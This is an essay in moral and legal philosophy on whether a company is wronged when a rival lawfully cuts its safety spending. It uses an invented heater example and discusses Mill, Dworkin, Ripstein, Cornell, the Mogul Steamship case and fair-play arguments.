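# Whether a company is wronged when a rival lawfully lowers its safety standards

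## The question and the distinctions it needs

Making products safer than the law requires usually costs a company money, and a rival that meets only the legal minimum can often undercut it. Moral philosophers and legal theorists ask whether the company that loses out has merely suffered a setback or has been wronged by its rival, and so has a complaint of its own. The question belongs to a wider debate about competition. In *Competition Wrongs*, the legal scholar Cornell (2020) observes that writers on rights often cite trade lost to a competitor as a prime example of a harm that wrongs nobody. Cornell accepts the example but denies that it holds for every loss a competitor inflicts. A rival that lawfully spends less on safety is an awkward case for both sides of the debate, because it offers the lower price that competition is supposed to reward but achieves it partly by leaving out a protection.

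### Alder and Birch

Alder and Birch are two invented companies that sell portable heaters. A cut-off switch turns a heater off when it overheats or tips over. The law does not require one. Alder fits one anyway, at a cost of 6 a heater, which brings its unit cost to 40. It sells each heater at 50 and earns 10. Birch leaves the switch out, has a unit cost of 34 and charges 45. Birch takes 10,000 sales from Alder, and Alder loses 100,000 in profit.

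In this example, Birch tells no lies about its heaters, has promised Alder nothing, and sells well above cost, earning 11 a heater. The familiar complaints against a competitor (fraud, breach of contract, predatory pricing) therefore do not apply. That leaves a *lawful safety reduction*, which means spending less on safety than before, or than rivals do, while meeting every legal requirement. Compared with Alder's price and cost, Birch saves 6 a heater, passes 5 on to its customers and keeps 1. These numbers do not show whether the saving is worth the extra risk of fire.

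### Harm, acting wrongly and wronging

Alder has lost 100,000, and on the usual account that is enough to say that Birch harmed it. The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg, in *Harm and Self-Interest*, uses what he calls the orthodox analysis: a person is harmed when someone invades (blocks or thwarts) one of their interests, and they have an interest in whatever they stand to gain or lose by. Alder had a stake in the 10,000 sales it lost, so it was harmed. Feinberg distinguishes such losses from disappointment, however strong. Football fans with no money on a match may badly want their team to win but have no stake in the result. Similarly, a director of Alder who finds Birch's heaters shoddy and is upset to see them in the shops has not been harmed by that. *Competitive harm* is a loss of customers, profit, staff or position that a rival's conduct causes.

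Some writers use "harm" only for a setback that is also a wrong. On that definition, we would have to answer the main question before we could say that Birch had harmed Alder, so the plainer sense is more useful.

In that plainer sense, harm and wrong can each occur without the other. If Birch had invented a better heater, Alder might have lost the same 10,000 sales, but few people would think it had a grievance. Wrongs without harm are less obvious but not rare. Suppose a Birch engineer enters Alder's factory one night without permission, looks around out of curiosity, learns nothing useful and leaves everything as it was. Alder is no worse off, yet it has good reason to object. Ripstein (2006), in *Beyond the Harm Principle*, uses harmless trespasses like this to argue that preventing harm cannot be the only basis for what a liberal state prohibits. So Alder's loss of 100,000 does not by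 itself show that Birch wronged it, and the absence of a loss would not have ruled that out.

Acting wrongly also differs from wronging someone. To *act wrongly* is to do what one ought not to do, whether or not any particular person has a complaint. To *wrong someone* is to act in a way that gives a particular party a complaint. Cornell's examples of conduct that may be wrong without wronging anybody are tax evasion, illegal drug use and the felling of old-growth trees. Michael Thompson (2004), in *What Is It to Wrong Someone?*, marks the difference by the form of the judgement. "X wronged Y by doing A" relates two parties, while "X did wrong in doing A" mentions only one. Someone who thinks that the switch would have prevented fires cheaply may well say that Birch did wrong in leaving it out, but doubt that Birch wronged Alder. It is unsettled what makes a wrong act a wrong *to* someone.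 Stroud, in *Relational Wrongs and the Demands of Justice*, starts from the premise that only some wrong acts wrong somebody in particular, and finds the theoretical grounds for identifying them obscure.

### Who may complain

The difference matters because it determines who may respond to the act, and how. On Cornell's account, a wronged party may feel personal resentment, demand an apology or compensation, and forgive. A bystander may be indignant or even outraged, but is in no position to do any of these things. A party has *moral standing* if it is entitled to complain in its own name.

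Compare Alder with a kettle maker in the next street that has lost nothing. Both can call Birch's heaters dangerous, write to the newspapers and lobby for a stricter law. If Birch has wronged Alder, then Alder can do something more. It can write to Birch and ask what Birch intends to do about the 100,000. If Birch has not wronged it, that letter is out of place, and Alder is in the kettle maker's position with worse accounts. (Standing need not be exclusive. A third heater maker that also lost sales to Birch might have a complaint as good as Alder's.)

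Two complications arise because Alder is a company. First, a company cannot feel resentment, although its owners and staff can. Cornell speaks of a corporation's resentment, but anyone who finds this strained can rely more on the demand for apology or repair, which a company can clearly make and receive. Second, legal standing to sue is at most evidence of moral standing. A legislature may let competitors sue simply because they are well placed to enforce rules that protect the public, even if they have no moral grievance.

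### Claim-rights, liberties and interests

People use "right" for several different things, and arguments about competition go astray when the meaning shifts halfway through. The American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld (1879–1918) drew the distinctions that most writers still use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in its entry *Rights*, gives definitions that come to this:

- A has a *claim-right* that B do something if and only if B has a duty to A to do it.
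- A has a *liberty* to do something if and only if A has no duty not to do it. (Hohfeld's own word was "privilege".)

An employee has a claim-right to her wages because her employer owes them to her. Someone who finds a shell on a beach has a liberty to pick it up. Two walkers can have that liberty over the same shell. If one gets there first, the other loses the shell but has no complaint, because nobody owed it to either of them. Alder and Birch are in much the same position towards a customer. Each is free to sell to her, and neither has a claim-right to her business. Alder's liberty to sell heaters also doesn't imply that other companies have a duty not to get in its way. Such a duty may exist, but it needs a separate argument.

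A mere interest gives its holder less than either. Alder has an interest in anything that affects its profits, including how cold the winter is, but that alone doesn't mean anyone owes it a duty.

Duties and liberties also hold between particular parties. If a man promises his sister not to sell the family house, he has no liberty to sell it as far as she is concerned, but his neighbour has no claim-right that he keep it. Similarly, Birch might owe its customers a duty to fit the switch but be free, as far as Alder is concerned, to leave it out. Breaking no law gives Birch only a *legal* liberty. Legal rights derive from a society's laws and moral rights from moral reasons, so complying with the law doesn't settle whether Birch morally wronged Alder.

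Claim-rights also exist in advance, which matters a good deal for Alder. The employee can insist on her wages before payday, and a person who holds a claim-right can usually waive it. Wronging, by contrast, concerns how two parties stand after the act. The question of whether Alder had a claim-right is therefore whether it could have told Birch, while the new heater was still being designed, "you owe it to us to fit a switch". Cornell points out that once a wrong has occurred, one can always say that the victim had a "right" not to suffer it. But a right of that sort is only another name for the wrong, so it can't explain it.

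### Four ways Birch may set Alder back

So far, "Alder's loss" has referred to lost sales. Birch's choice could set Alder back in at least three other ways, and the answer may be different for each of the four.

The lost trade is the setback most like what any cheaper rival would cause. It can lead to other losses. Cornell lists employees, reputation and access to capital, as well as customers and profits, among the things a company may lose through a competitor's misconduct, and a bank may well lend less readily to a heater maker with falling sales. Alder suffers all this even if no Birch heater ever catches fire. The same 10,000 buyers account for both Alder's loss and Birch's gain.

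Next, Alder comes under pressure to drop its own switch. If it cuts its price to 45 to win the buyers back, it earns 5 a heater with the switch and 11 without. Alder is free to keep the switch, but doing so now means giving up 6 of a possible 11 on each heater, compared with 6 of 16 at the old price. The people who run Alder may mind this pressure for reasons other than money. Feinberg says a person can have a stake in long-range aims, including the advancement of a cause. A firm whose founders set out to make heaters that don't burn houses down arguably has a stake of that kind, and Birch has made its aim harder to pursue. This doesn't apply to a firm that fitted the switch just to attract buyers, since all it has lost is a selling point.

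A fire would harm Alder in another way. If newspapers report that a Birch heater set a flat on fire, some readers will remember only that portable heaters are dangerous. Alder then loses sales to people who were never tempted by Birch's price but now decide not to buy a heater at all. Feinberg describes *pooled interests*, which arise where circumstances lead or force separate parties to share the risk of a common failure. Heater makers may have a pooled interest in the reputation of heaters, whether they want one or not. Birch does not profit from this loss and probably shares it. Alder would suffer it even if Birch had never taken any of its customers.

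For the remaining setback, suppose that Alder had made a *voluntary safety commitment*, a published undertaking to keep a safety standard that the law does not require, and had bought the machinery for fitting switches because it relied on the other heater makers to share the commitment. Birch then stays out, or joins and later leaves. Alder now objects that Birch let it down, and the strength of that objection depends on their earlier dealings. A promise gives the person who receives it a claim-right, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, so if Birch had promised Alder to fit the switch, it would be fairly clear how Birch wronged Alder. Alder's complaint is much weaker if it merely hoped Birch would fit the switch and Birch did nothing to encourage that hope. A joint statement of good intentions falls somewhere in between.

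A person could quite consistently think that Alder has no complaint about the 100,000 and a good one about an abandoned pledge.

### Three answers

About any of these setbacks, one can say one of three things:

- *No wrong.* Birch harmed Alder, and perhaps acted wrongly, but Alder has no complaint of its own.
- *A violated right.* Alder had a claim-right against Birch, for instance a right to fair treatment in competition, and Birch violated it.
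- *A wrong without a violated right.* Birch wronged Alder by harming it through the breach of a *public norm*, a requirement owed to the community as a whole, although Alder had no claim-right that Birch comply.

People who say Alder was not wronged and people who say its right was violated may both assume that every wrong violates somebody's right. They would then disagree only about whether Alder had such a right. The remaining answer rejects that assumption. Cornell defends a view of this type for competitors injured by illicit tactics, but most of his examples involve breaking a law, and Birch has broken none.

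Birch may have wronged other people whether or not it wronged Alder, so showing that it did not wrong Alder would not be enough to defend its heaters. A buyer who did not realise that the heater had no switch, and whose curtains catch fire, may have a serious complaint against Birch. So may the family in the flat upstairs, who bear part of the risk though they bought nothing and got no discount. If Birch did wrong Alder, and paid it the full 100,000 with an apology, Alder could accept for itself but could not forgive Birch on the family's behalf.

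## The view that losing to a lawful rival is no wrong

Philosophers usually answer that Birch harmed Alder but did not wrong it. John Stuart Mill gave an early version of this answer in *On Liberty* (1859). He pointed out that whoever gets into an overcrowded profession or does well in a competitive examination gains by other people's loss, including "their wasted exertion and their disappointment". He thought that people in general do better if nobody has to hold back for fear of causing such losses, and concluded that disappointed competitors have no right, "either legal or moral", to be spared them.

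### Swimming in separate lanes

Arthur Ripstein reaches the same conclusion without adding up benefits. In *Beyond the Harm Principle* he proposes that the state should protect people's sovereignty rather than prevent harm. Roughly, each person is entitled to independence within a sphere of their own, and others wrong them by intruding on it. Many losses involve no intrusion. In passages that Cornell quotes, Ripstein gives the examples of a maker who loses customers to a better mousetrap, a restaurant that suffers when the hotel next door closes, and a shopper who arrives after someone else has taken the last of the milk. For Ripstein, a fair contest does not result in "the despotism of the winner over the loser", however badly the loser does.

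Ronald Dworkin, in *Justice for Hedgehogs* (2011), compares people to swimmers in marked lanes. Each may concentrate on their own race, even though one swimmer's win means that another loses. He calls the loser's setback "bare competition harm". One of his examples is a small grocer in a town where a supermarket chain happens to open a store. The grocer stands in the way of someone else's plans, but nobody has taken over a decision that belongs to him, such as what happens to his body. Clayton and Stemplowska (2014) explain the view of responsibility behind this in *Dignified Morality*. Dworkin thinks that living well means choosing one's own projects and accepting that life may go better or worse as a result. Almost any project affects what other people can achieve, so nobody could live that way if competition harm were banned.

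Put into steps, the case against Alder's complaint runs like this:

1. Alder did not own its customers' trade. They were free to buy elsewhere.
2. Nobody can have a general duty not to take trade from competitors. Anyone who opened a shop, applied for a job or improved a product would be in breach of it.
3. One party wrongs another only by invading something that already belongs to the other, such as its property, its rights under a contract or a decision that is its own to make.
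4. Birch invaded nothing of that kind. It offered heaters for sale and people bought them.
5. So Birch harmed Alder without wronging it.

Feinberg's definitions in *Harm to Others* (1984) also support this view. For the purposes of the criminal law, he counts a setback as a harm only if it is also a wrong, and he holds that wronging someone involves violating their right. On those definitions, a company that loses customers in fair competition has suffered a setback but has been neither wronged nor harmed.

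The view depends mostly on the claim about invasion. The point about ordinary life rules out a duty never to take a rival's trade, but not a duty to avoid taking it in one particular way, such as by leaving out a cheap protection. That narrower duty would be quite easy to follow, and Alder was already doing what it would require. Defenders of the view can reply that Birch may have a duty to fit the switch, but owes it to the people whose curtains may catch fire. To show that Birch owes it to Alder as well, someone would have to identify something of Alder's that Birch took. This reply assumes, as the American judge Benjamin Cardozo put it, that a wrong "imports the violation of a right", and not everyone accepts that.

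Dworkin applies the argument even when the loser dies. He imagines two hikers, both bitten by a snake, who run for the only vial of antidote. He thinks the one who starts nearer and gets there first may drink it, and the other may not kill her to get it. Clayton and Stemplowska point out that critics who worry about luck would rather toss a coin. They add that Dworkin seems committed to letting the winner drink even if she won because her rich parents had bought her better running shoes.

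If Dworkin is right about the hikers, even bankruptcy would not give Alder a complaint. If he is wrong, it's less clear that anything follows for heaters, because Birch won by leaving out a part that Alder could have left out too, not by luck.

### The tea ships

Lawyers call a loss of this kind *damnum sine injuria*, roughly "loss without legal injury". A standard English example comes from the China tea trade, where a group of shipowners formed an association to raise their profits. They shut out the Mogul Steamship Company, gave a 5% rebate to shippers who dealt only with members, and threatened to dismiss agents who dealt with Mogul. When Mogul sent ships to the loading port, the members sent more ships and undercut it. Mogul sued for conspiracy and lost.

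In the Court of Appeal's decision in *Mogul Steamship Company Limited v McGregor Gow and Co* (1889), Lord Justice Bowen said that a trader may not harm a rival by such means as fraud, misrepresentation, intimidation, obstruction or molestation. He said the defendant shipowners had done none of these and had merely fought "a war of competition". He also considered a rule that would let people trade freely but forbid any act likely to harm other traders. He called it "a strange and impossible counsel of perfection", in a passage that the study site Casebriefs reproduces.

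The losing company in that case was treated more harshly than Alder, because the shipowners targeted it specifically, whereas Birch could have lowered its standards without thinking of Alder at all. More than a century after the decision, Ross (1996) reported in *The Evolving Tort of Conspiracy to Restrain Trade Under Canadian Common Law* that Canadian courts had never rejected it.

In *Mogul Steamship Co Ltd v McGregor, Gow and Co* (decided in December 1891 and reported in 1892), the House of Lords again held that Mogul had no right to sue. A majority also thought that the members could not have enforced their agreement against one another. So a court may refuse to enforce an agreement and still give nothing to a company that the agreement hurts. Someone who thinks that Birch ought to have fitted the switch, but owes Alder nothing for leaving it out, takes a similar moral position.

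The case is less help on whether Alder has a moral grievance. The Competition Act 1998 would now prohibit such a cartel in Britain, so the law on which competition is allowed has changed, and it may change again. Bowen's reasoning also differs from Dworkin's. Bowen asked whether the shipowners had "just cause or excuse" for the damage they did, and found one in their wish to win trade. He therefore treated deliberate damage to a rival as needing an excuse, whereas Dworkin's swimmers need none because each has stayed in their own lane. If Birch does need an excuse, leaving out a safety device may be a weaker one than charging less for freight.

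### A cost that Alder chose

Alder's directors freely chose to spend 6 a heater on the switch. Birch had no part in that decision, so it is hard to see how it could give Birch a duty. If Alder had fitted gold-plated switches at 20 each, Birch would plainly not have had to match it. And if one company's spending could bind its rivals, any company could add to its rivals' obligations just by spending more. Dworkin takes a similar view of expensive tastes. As Clayton and Stemplowska explain, he thinks that people who cultivate them must accept without complaint that they may end up less satisfied. On this argument, Alder has a taste for safe heaters and must pay for it itself.

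The better argument for this view is that Alder never had a right against Birch and could not give itself one by spending money. A similar but weaker argument is that Alder knew it might lose sales, and so cannot complain now that it has lost them. Wolff (2006) answers this well in *Libertarianism, Utility, and Economic Competition*, pointing out that someone who knowingly moves to a high-crime area because houses are cheap there still has rights against thieves. Knowingly taking a risk does not cancel a right one already had.

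Even the better argument works only if the switch was optional. If every heater maker owes it to users to fit one, Alder paid for something that Birch also had a duty to pay for, rather than indulging an expensive taste. Its position is then closer to that of a shop whose rival evades tax. Birch's duty would come from the danger to users, not from Alder's choice, so the gold-plated switch is no longer a fair comparison. Anyone who still thinks that Alder has no complaint must say that Birch owed the duty only to users, which repeats the claim about invasion.

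### What Birch may still owe to others

Dworkin separates competition harm from *unintended harm*, the harmful side effects of what people do. He thinks moral rules limit these effects and require people to put some of them right. If a Birch heater sets fire to the flat upstairs, the family there suffers unintended harm. They were not competing with anybody, so the swimming-lane analogy gives them no reason to put up with it. Birch could therefore owe the family a great deal even if it owes Alder nothing.

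Alder may also campaign as a citizen for a law that requires the switch. It probably understands the danger better than most people, which is a reason to listen to it, but that knowledge doesn't mean it has been wronged.

Some writers go further and limit what such a campaign could properly achieve. *Ethics, Rights, and White's Antitrust Skepticism* (Long, 2016) discusses Mark White's view that wrongs are violations of rights and that the state may restrain only wrongs. White treats the effects of monopolistic conduct as mere harms, like those a firm does to customers when it changes or discontinues a product. If he is right, Alder can't properly ask the state to make the switch compulsory until it shows whose rights a firm violates by selling a heater without one.

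But one can deny that Birch wronged Alder without accepting any of this. Mill gave disappointed competitors no rights, yet he thought it undeniable in principle that the state may make employers take sanitary precautions and protect workers in dangerous jobs. Long gives another reason to prefer Mill's position, which is that acts that wrong nobody could together do enough harm to make life miserable or impossible.

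### Alder's resentment

The kettle maker in the next street can campaign for the switch too. But Alder's owners will probably resent Birch, not merely disapprove of it as the kettle maker might. Anyone who denies that Birch wronged Alder's owners has to explain this difference.

The obvious explanation is that Alder lost 100,000 and the kettle maker lost nothing. People take losses personally. Someone who misses out on a job may resent the successful candidate for months while knowing that the candidate did nothing to them. Resentment involves the thought that the other person has wronged you, and that thought can be false even when the feeling is natural.

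This reply makes the view consistent but gives it little support, since a defender of almost any moral theory could dismiss awkward reactions in the same way. Suppose instead that Birch got its unit cost down to 34 by finding a cheaper factory, and that its heaters do have the switch. Alder loses the same 10,000 sales. If its owners are exactly as bitter as before, the defender is probably right that they are bitter about the money. If they calm down on learning that the switch is there, they cannot have been reacting to the loss alone. The second reaction seems more likely, at least among owners who care about fires.

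A defender can still say that the missing switch adds only indignation about the danger, which the kettle maker shares, and that people who are also losing money mistake the mixture for a personal grievance. To test this, suppose Birch recalls every heater, fits the switches and compensates anyone who had a fire, but offers Alder nothing. Indignation on behalf of users should then fade. If Alder's owners thought it over calmly and still believed Birch owed them an apology, it would be harder to put their feelings down to a mixture. It's not obvious that they would, and some might decide the matter was closed.

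### Why nobody owns their customers

The argument against Alder began from the claim that it had no right to its customers' trade. Wolff asks why not. He imagines a man who employs scribes to copy texts, until a richer rival sets up a printing press and puts him out of business. This may ruin the owner as thoroughly as if the rival had burned down his premises or an employee had stolen the year's takings. Wolff thinks we need to explain why the owner has rights against arson and theft but none against the printing press.

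Several explanations assume what they should prove. Appealing to the rival's liberty fails because liberty does not include violating other people's rights, and the question is whether the rival has violated any. It is also not enough that the customers could have left anyway, since the employee who stole the takings could say that the firm would have lost as much if all its customers had gone elsewhere that year. Wolff finds it suspiciously convenient to put a right to compete on the list of basic rights and leave protection from competition off it.

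A society could also draw up the list differently, for example by giving whoever first makes a product the sole right to sell it. In 1621, England was said to have 700 monopolies, on goods including soap and buttons.

Wolff concludes that free competition needs a defence from its results, and he reads Mill as giving one: competition brings innovation and cheap, good products. His target is narrower than the view that Birch did not wrong Alder. He is arguing with libertarians who start from natural rights and refuse to appeal to consequences, and Dworkin, who favoured considerable redistribution from rich to poor, was not one of them. Still, the monopolies are awkward for anyone who says that life would be impossible if competitors had rights against each other. People bought monopoly soap and got on with their lives. (Dworkin was also thinking of competition for jobs and lovers, where "impossible"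 is nearer the mark.)

If competition is justified by its results, those results need checking in Birch's case. The legal economist Richard Posner, whom Cornell cites for contrast, says that when a petrol station takes customers from the one opposite, there is a private cost but no social cost, because one station's loss is the other's gain. Alder loses 100,000. Birch earns 110,000 on the same 10,000 sales, and buyers pay 50,000 less than they would have paid Alder. The net gain is 60,000, which is what Birch saved by leaving out 10,000 switches. If those switches would have prevented more than 60,000 worth of burns and damage, the public is worse off, and the usual defence of competition fails for these sales.

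Even so, the figures don't obviously give Alder a complaint. Other people's gains cancel out its loss of 100,000 whether or not the switches were worth fitting. Whether there is an overall loss depends on the fires, which happen to other people.

### Which means are fair

Mill made an exception to his rule about disappointed competitors. He wrote that society should interfere when someone succeeds by means "which it is contrary to the general interest to permit", and he named fraud, treachery and force. The reason he gave covers more than those three means, although one can also read them as a complete list, under which Birch did nothing wrong. If fraud is wrong because permitting it is bad for people in general, the same could be true of selling heaters that start fires a switch costing 6 would have prevented.

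Other remarks in the same chapter give some support to the broader reading. Mill calls trade "a social act" that in principle falls within society's jurisdiction. He leaves sellers free because he thinks this is the best way to get cheap, good-quality products, and because buyers can go elsewhere. But the freedom to go elsewhere is a weak check on sellers if buyers can't tell that a heater has no switch. Mill's usual remedy for a hidden danger is information. He thinks the state may require sellers to label poisons, since a buyer "cannot wish not to know", and that an adult who knows of a danger should in general be free to run it. So a label on Birch's heaters might well have satisfied him as far as buyers were concerned, but it would do nothing for the family upstairs, who never had a choice about the heater.

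The broader reading makes Birch answerable to society, but not clearly to Alder. Mill's exception concerns when society should interfere, and he does not say that the defeated competitor then acquires a right. He also remarks that clashes of interest often arise from bad institutions and are unavoidable while those institutions last. A follower of Mill could tell Alder that its complaint is against the legislature.

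But once the means matter, Alder may have been wronged even though its loss came from competition. Ripstein attaches a condition to his view: losses in competition wrong nobody "if contests really are fair" and people enter them voluntarily. Birch won fairly if a fair contest requires only that nobody uses force or fraud or takes what belongs to someone else. But if fairness also requires competitors to bear the same basic costs of protecting the public, Alder can accept what Ripstein says about mousetraps and still claim that Birch did not meet his condition.

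## The view that competitors have a right to fair treatment

Alder could claim that it had a right to a fair contest, and that Birch violated this right by leaving out a protection that Alder paid for. Companies often make this claim by asking for a level playing field, but it is harder to say exactly what Birch owed Alder. Birch might have taken something that belonged to Alder much as property does. It might have broken the rules of a contest that both companies had entered. Or it might have benefited from other companies' restraint without restraining itself. Cornell argues against all three explanations.

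Cornell begins with what an appeal to a right should achieve, and his model is a break-in. A burglar wrongs the owner of the house and not her neighbour, because the house is hers. Her right also matters when there is no burglar about, since it lets her invite some people in and turn others away. And losing control of her home is a fair description of what the burglar did to her. So a right that explains a wrong should meet three tests:

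- It belongs specifically to the party who was wronged.
- It does some work of its own, such as guiding what people do beforehand, and isn't just a label for certain wrongs.
- It gives a plausible description of what the wronged party lost.

Cornell insists on the first two tests and only hopes for the third.

A right to "a level playing field" does little to support this view. A small start-up can't compete with Google on an equal footing, and Cornell sees no right to do so. The start-up may have a right to face the same rules as Google, but that right is chiefly against the state, and Alder and Birch already face the same rules.

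### A right in one's trade

The best-known attempt to give a company something like property in its trade came from a dispute over war news. During the First World War, the British and French barred International News Service (INS) staff from the front and from the European telegraph cables because INS had published material that favoured Germany. INS began copying the stories of its larger rival, the Associated Press (AP), from bulletin boards and early newspaper editions in the eastern United States. It telegraphed them west, where its client newspapers could print them as soon as the AP's members did, and occasionally sooner. The AP, which was spending about $3.5 million a year on gathering news, sued INS.

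In the U.S. Supreme Court's *International News Service v. The Associated Press* (1918), Justice Mahlon Pitney, writing for the majority, accepted that nobody owns the news as against the public, so anyone who buys a newspaper may tell other people what is in it. But he thought that news was "quasi property" between the two news agencies, because both made their living by selling it, and that INS was trying to "reap where it has not sown".

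Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes denied that a thing becomes property because it is valuable or took work to produce. He objected only that INS, by not naming its source, implied that it had gathered the news itself, an impression it could correct by crediting the AP. Justice Louis Brandeis would have let INS continue. He pointed out that a company that follows a pioneer into a new market profits from the pioneer's labour and expense, and that the law encourages this. Until then, he said, courts had found competition unfair only where it involved fraud, force or some other prohibited act.

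Cornell doesn't say who was right. He grants that Pitney offered the right kind of explanation, since one can imagine the AP refusing INS a story, letting it use one, or even selling it one. But he objects that few other business losses fit this pattern. For example, POM Wonderful, a pomegranate juice company, sued Coca-Cola over a drink whose label featured the words "pomegranate blueberry", although it contained only 0.3% pomegranate juice and 0.2% blueberry. POM owned neither the customers who bought the drink nor pomegranate juice's good reputation. It could hardly have objected if Coca-Cola had used that reputation to sell real pomegranate juice, and it had no power to let Coca-Cola mislead people.

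The property explanation fits Alder even less well. INS took stories that the AP had paid to produce, whereas Birch left out Alder's switch instead of copying it. Birch would come closest to copying if buyers trusted portable heaters because Alder's had been safe for years, and Birch made its sales because of that trust. It would then be reaping what Alder had sown. But Alder could not have complained if Birch had relied on the same trust and put a switch in every heater, so Alder doesn't own the trust, and its objection is to the missing switch. If the problem is that buyers wrongly assume there is a switch, Holmes's remedy would be a label telling them there isn't.

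Pitney also wrote more broadly, without relying on property, that each competitor has a duty "not unnecessarily or unfairly to injure" the other's business. Alder needs a duty of this sort because Birch would owe it to Alder and not just to the public. But the duty has little content until someone says what "unfairly" covers, and Pitney said only that this depends on the character and circumstances of the business. A heater company couldn't tell from this whether it could leave out a switch.

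### The rules of the contest

A competitor's right to fair treatment might come from the rules of competition. Someone playing a board game can tell her opponent to take back an illegal move, and he owes it to her to do so. Cornell traces her right to the game's established rules and the players' commitment to each other to follow them. (The philosopher Margaret Gilbert has suggested that all rights rest on joint commitments.) If companies in the same market are like players in the same game, Alder might be entitled to hold Birch to the rules.

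Cornell doubts that markets are enough like games for the comparison to hold. Players usually accept a written set of rules when they start, pursue aims that matter only within the game, and can leave when it is over. People don't enter and leave the market this way, and they depend on it for a living.

He also argues that a right to have rivals keep the rules would leave out some of the companies that rule-breakers wrong. His example is a dispute between Lexmark, which makes printers and toner cartridges, and Static Control. Other firms refurbished Lexmark's used cartridges and sold them in competition with its new ones. Static Control supplied those firms with parts, including a chip that bypassed a lock Lexmark had put on some cartridges. It accused Lexmark of misleading customers into thinking they were legally required to return empty cartridges. The Supreme Court unanimously allowed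 the claim to go ahead, although Static Control did not sell cartridges in competition with Lexmark (SCOTUSblog, *Lexmark International, Inc. v. Static Control Components, Inc*, 2014).

Cornell thinks that widening the contest to include suppliers fails too, because players' rights are mutual. If Static Control could hold Lexmark to the rules, Lexmark could do the same to Static Control. Yet it is hard to see what complaint Lexmark would have if Static Control misled its own customers, the refurbishers.

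Suppose, similarly, that a small firm makes Alder's switches. When Alder loses 10,000 heater sales, the firm loses orders for 10,000 switches. It doesn't make heaters, so it isn't a party to any rules heater makers have accepted among themselves. Any complaint it has against Birch must therefore rest on something other than those rules.

Defenders of the right can reply that Static Control may have had a separate right, such as a right that Lexmark not damage its business by deceiving people. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Lexmark International, Inc. v. Static Control Components, Inc*, the Court thought that Static Control and the refurbishers might each suffer injury "directly and independently". Defenders can also say that the case shows, at most, that a right to rule-keeping doesn't explain every wrong in business. That matters to Cornell, who wants a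 general account, but Alder only needs the right to exist and Birch to have violated it.

Cornell also objects that such a right would cover too much. If Birch runs an illegal advertisement so clumsy that it drives customers to Alder, it would be odd for Alder to complain. In a board game, by contrast, a player can object to an opponent's illegal move even if it hurt the player who made it.

A believer in the right would naturally reply that Birch wronged Alder without harming it. The engineer who wandered around Alder's factory at night did no damage either, and Alder still had good reason to object. Cornell agrees that believers in the right should say this, but he finds it implausible in a market. He seems to be right about the advertisement, since it is hard to imagine Alder's directors demanding an apology for a blunder that brought them business. The factory case differs because Alder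 owns the factory, so the engineer needed permission even if the visit did no harm.

Defenders could instead narrow Alder's right to a right not to be disadvantaged by a rival's rule-breaking. Cornell calls this a placeholder because it names an injury but not anything Birch owed Alder beforehand. That objection seems a little hasty. Pedestrians plausibly have a right not to be injured by careless driving, and few people would call that right empty, though it also depends on what happens. Cornell could answer that the pedestrian's right protects her body, which was already hers, whereas Alder's sales did not already belong to Alder.

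The law allowed Birch's heater, so Alder could use this explanation only by showing that heater makers had some further rule and that Birch had accepted it.

### Doing one's share

In 1955 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart suggested that members of a joint enterprise whose rules limit their freedom can owe one another restraint without having promised it. He wrote that those who have followed the rules when required have "a right to a similar submission" from those who have benefited (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation*). According to lecture notes from Pomona College, the reasoning is that when some people give up part of their freedom to produce goods that everyone can enjoy, freedom becomes unequal, and it becomes equal again if the others accept the same restrictions.

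John Rawls later took up the idea, named it *fair play*, and dropped the mention of rights. In the 1964 version that Cornell quotes, a person has a duty to do their part in a scheme if it meets the following conditions:

1. The scheme is a mutually beneficial and just form of social cooperation.
2. It yields its advantages only if everyone, or nearly everyone, cooperates.
3. Cooperating requires some sacrifice from each person, or at least restricts their liberty.
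4. The benefits are free up to a point, so someone who knows that the others will do their part can share in the gain without doing the same.
5. The person has accepted the benefits.

Rawls's reason was that everyone's effort produces such benefits. Until people reach some understanding about how to share them, the benefits belong in fairness to no one, so no one may simply take them.

Heater makers could meet these conditions. Suppose that there are five of them, including Alder and Birch, and that all five have fitted switches for years at a cost of 6 a heater. Fires are rare, so landlords let tenants use portable heaters, and all five companies sell more. If Birch drops the switch, the landlords probably won't change their minds because of one company. Birch saves the 6 and still benefits from their confidence. (The scheme also has to be just. If the switches prevent hardly any fires,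 companies that all insist on fitting them may only be keeping heaters expensive.)

Robert Nozick denied that people can create duties for others just by giving them benefits. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he imagines that your neighbours find a public address system and decide to entertain the neighbourhood with it. They assign each adult a day to play records, tell stories and so on. You have sometimes opened your window to listen and enjoyed it. Nozick thinks you don't have to take your turn when your day comes, even though you have benefited and the others have gone to some trouble.

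The usual answer is that willingly accepting a benefit is different from merely receiving it. Nozick's listener did little more than hear a programme that was already playing. Someone who asked the neighbours for her favourite records and planned her evenings around the programme would find it harder to refuse to contribute. *Fairness Obligations and Non-acceptance of Benefits* lists Rawls and Nozick among the theorists who hold that benefits create obligations only if people accept them.

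So the kind of benefit Birch enjoys matters. *Fair Play, Reciprocity, and Natural Duties of Justice* reports general agreement that fair play applies to goods from which a group can exclude people. Public goods such as national defence are more difficult, because nobody can "accept" them in any usual sense. The good reputation of portable heaters is more like national defence, because Birch benefits from it by selling heaters and could refuse it only by leaving the business. A shared testing laboratory or a common safety mark would be different, because the other makers could keep Birch out and Birch could decline to use it.

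Cornell thinks the listener in Nozick's example ought to take her turn, at least if she hasn't openly disclaimed the benefit, but that her neighbours have no right to demand it. If the same is true of heaters, Birch could be acting unfairly without violating any of Alder's rights.

Cornell has a similar doubt about markets in general. Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker, obeys antitrust law, but it would be strange to say that this gives it a right that Microsoft obey the law too. Nearly everyone helps to sustain the market. A right that belonged to all of them could not explain why the rival who lost business has a special complaint. Cornell sees the same dilemma in every attempt to find such a right. A property-like right would belong to the injured competitor in particular but give it far too much, while a general right to other people's good conduct would give it nothing that everyone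 else in the market lacks.

But a right can have many holders and still explain a particular complaint. If a landlord promises twenty tenants to mend the roof and then doesn't, he wrongs each of them. The tenant whose piano is ruined can claim more than the others, but only because she lost more. Similarly, Alder could say that Birch owed it to all four of the other heater makers to include a switch, and that Alder's complaint is greater because it lost the most sales. The kettle maker has no such right, because it took no part in the scheme. This reply is much more convincing for five companies that know one another than for a whole economy.

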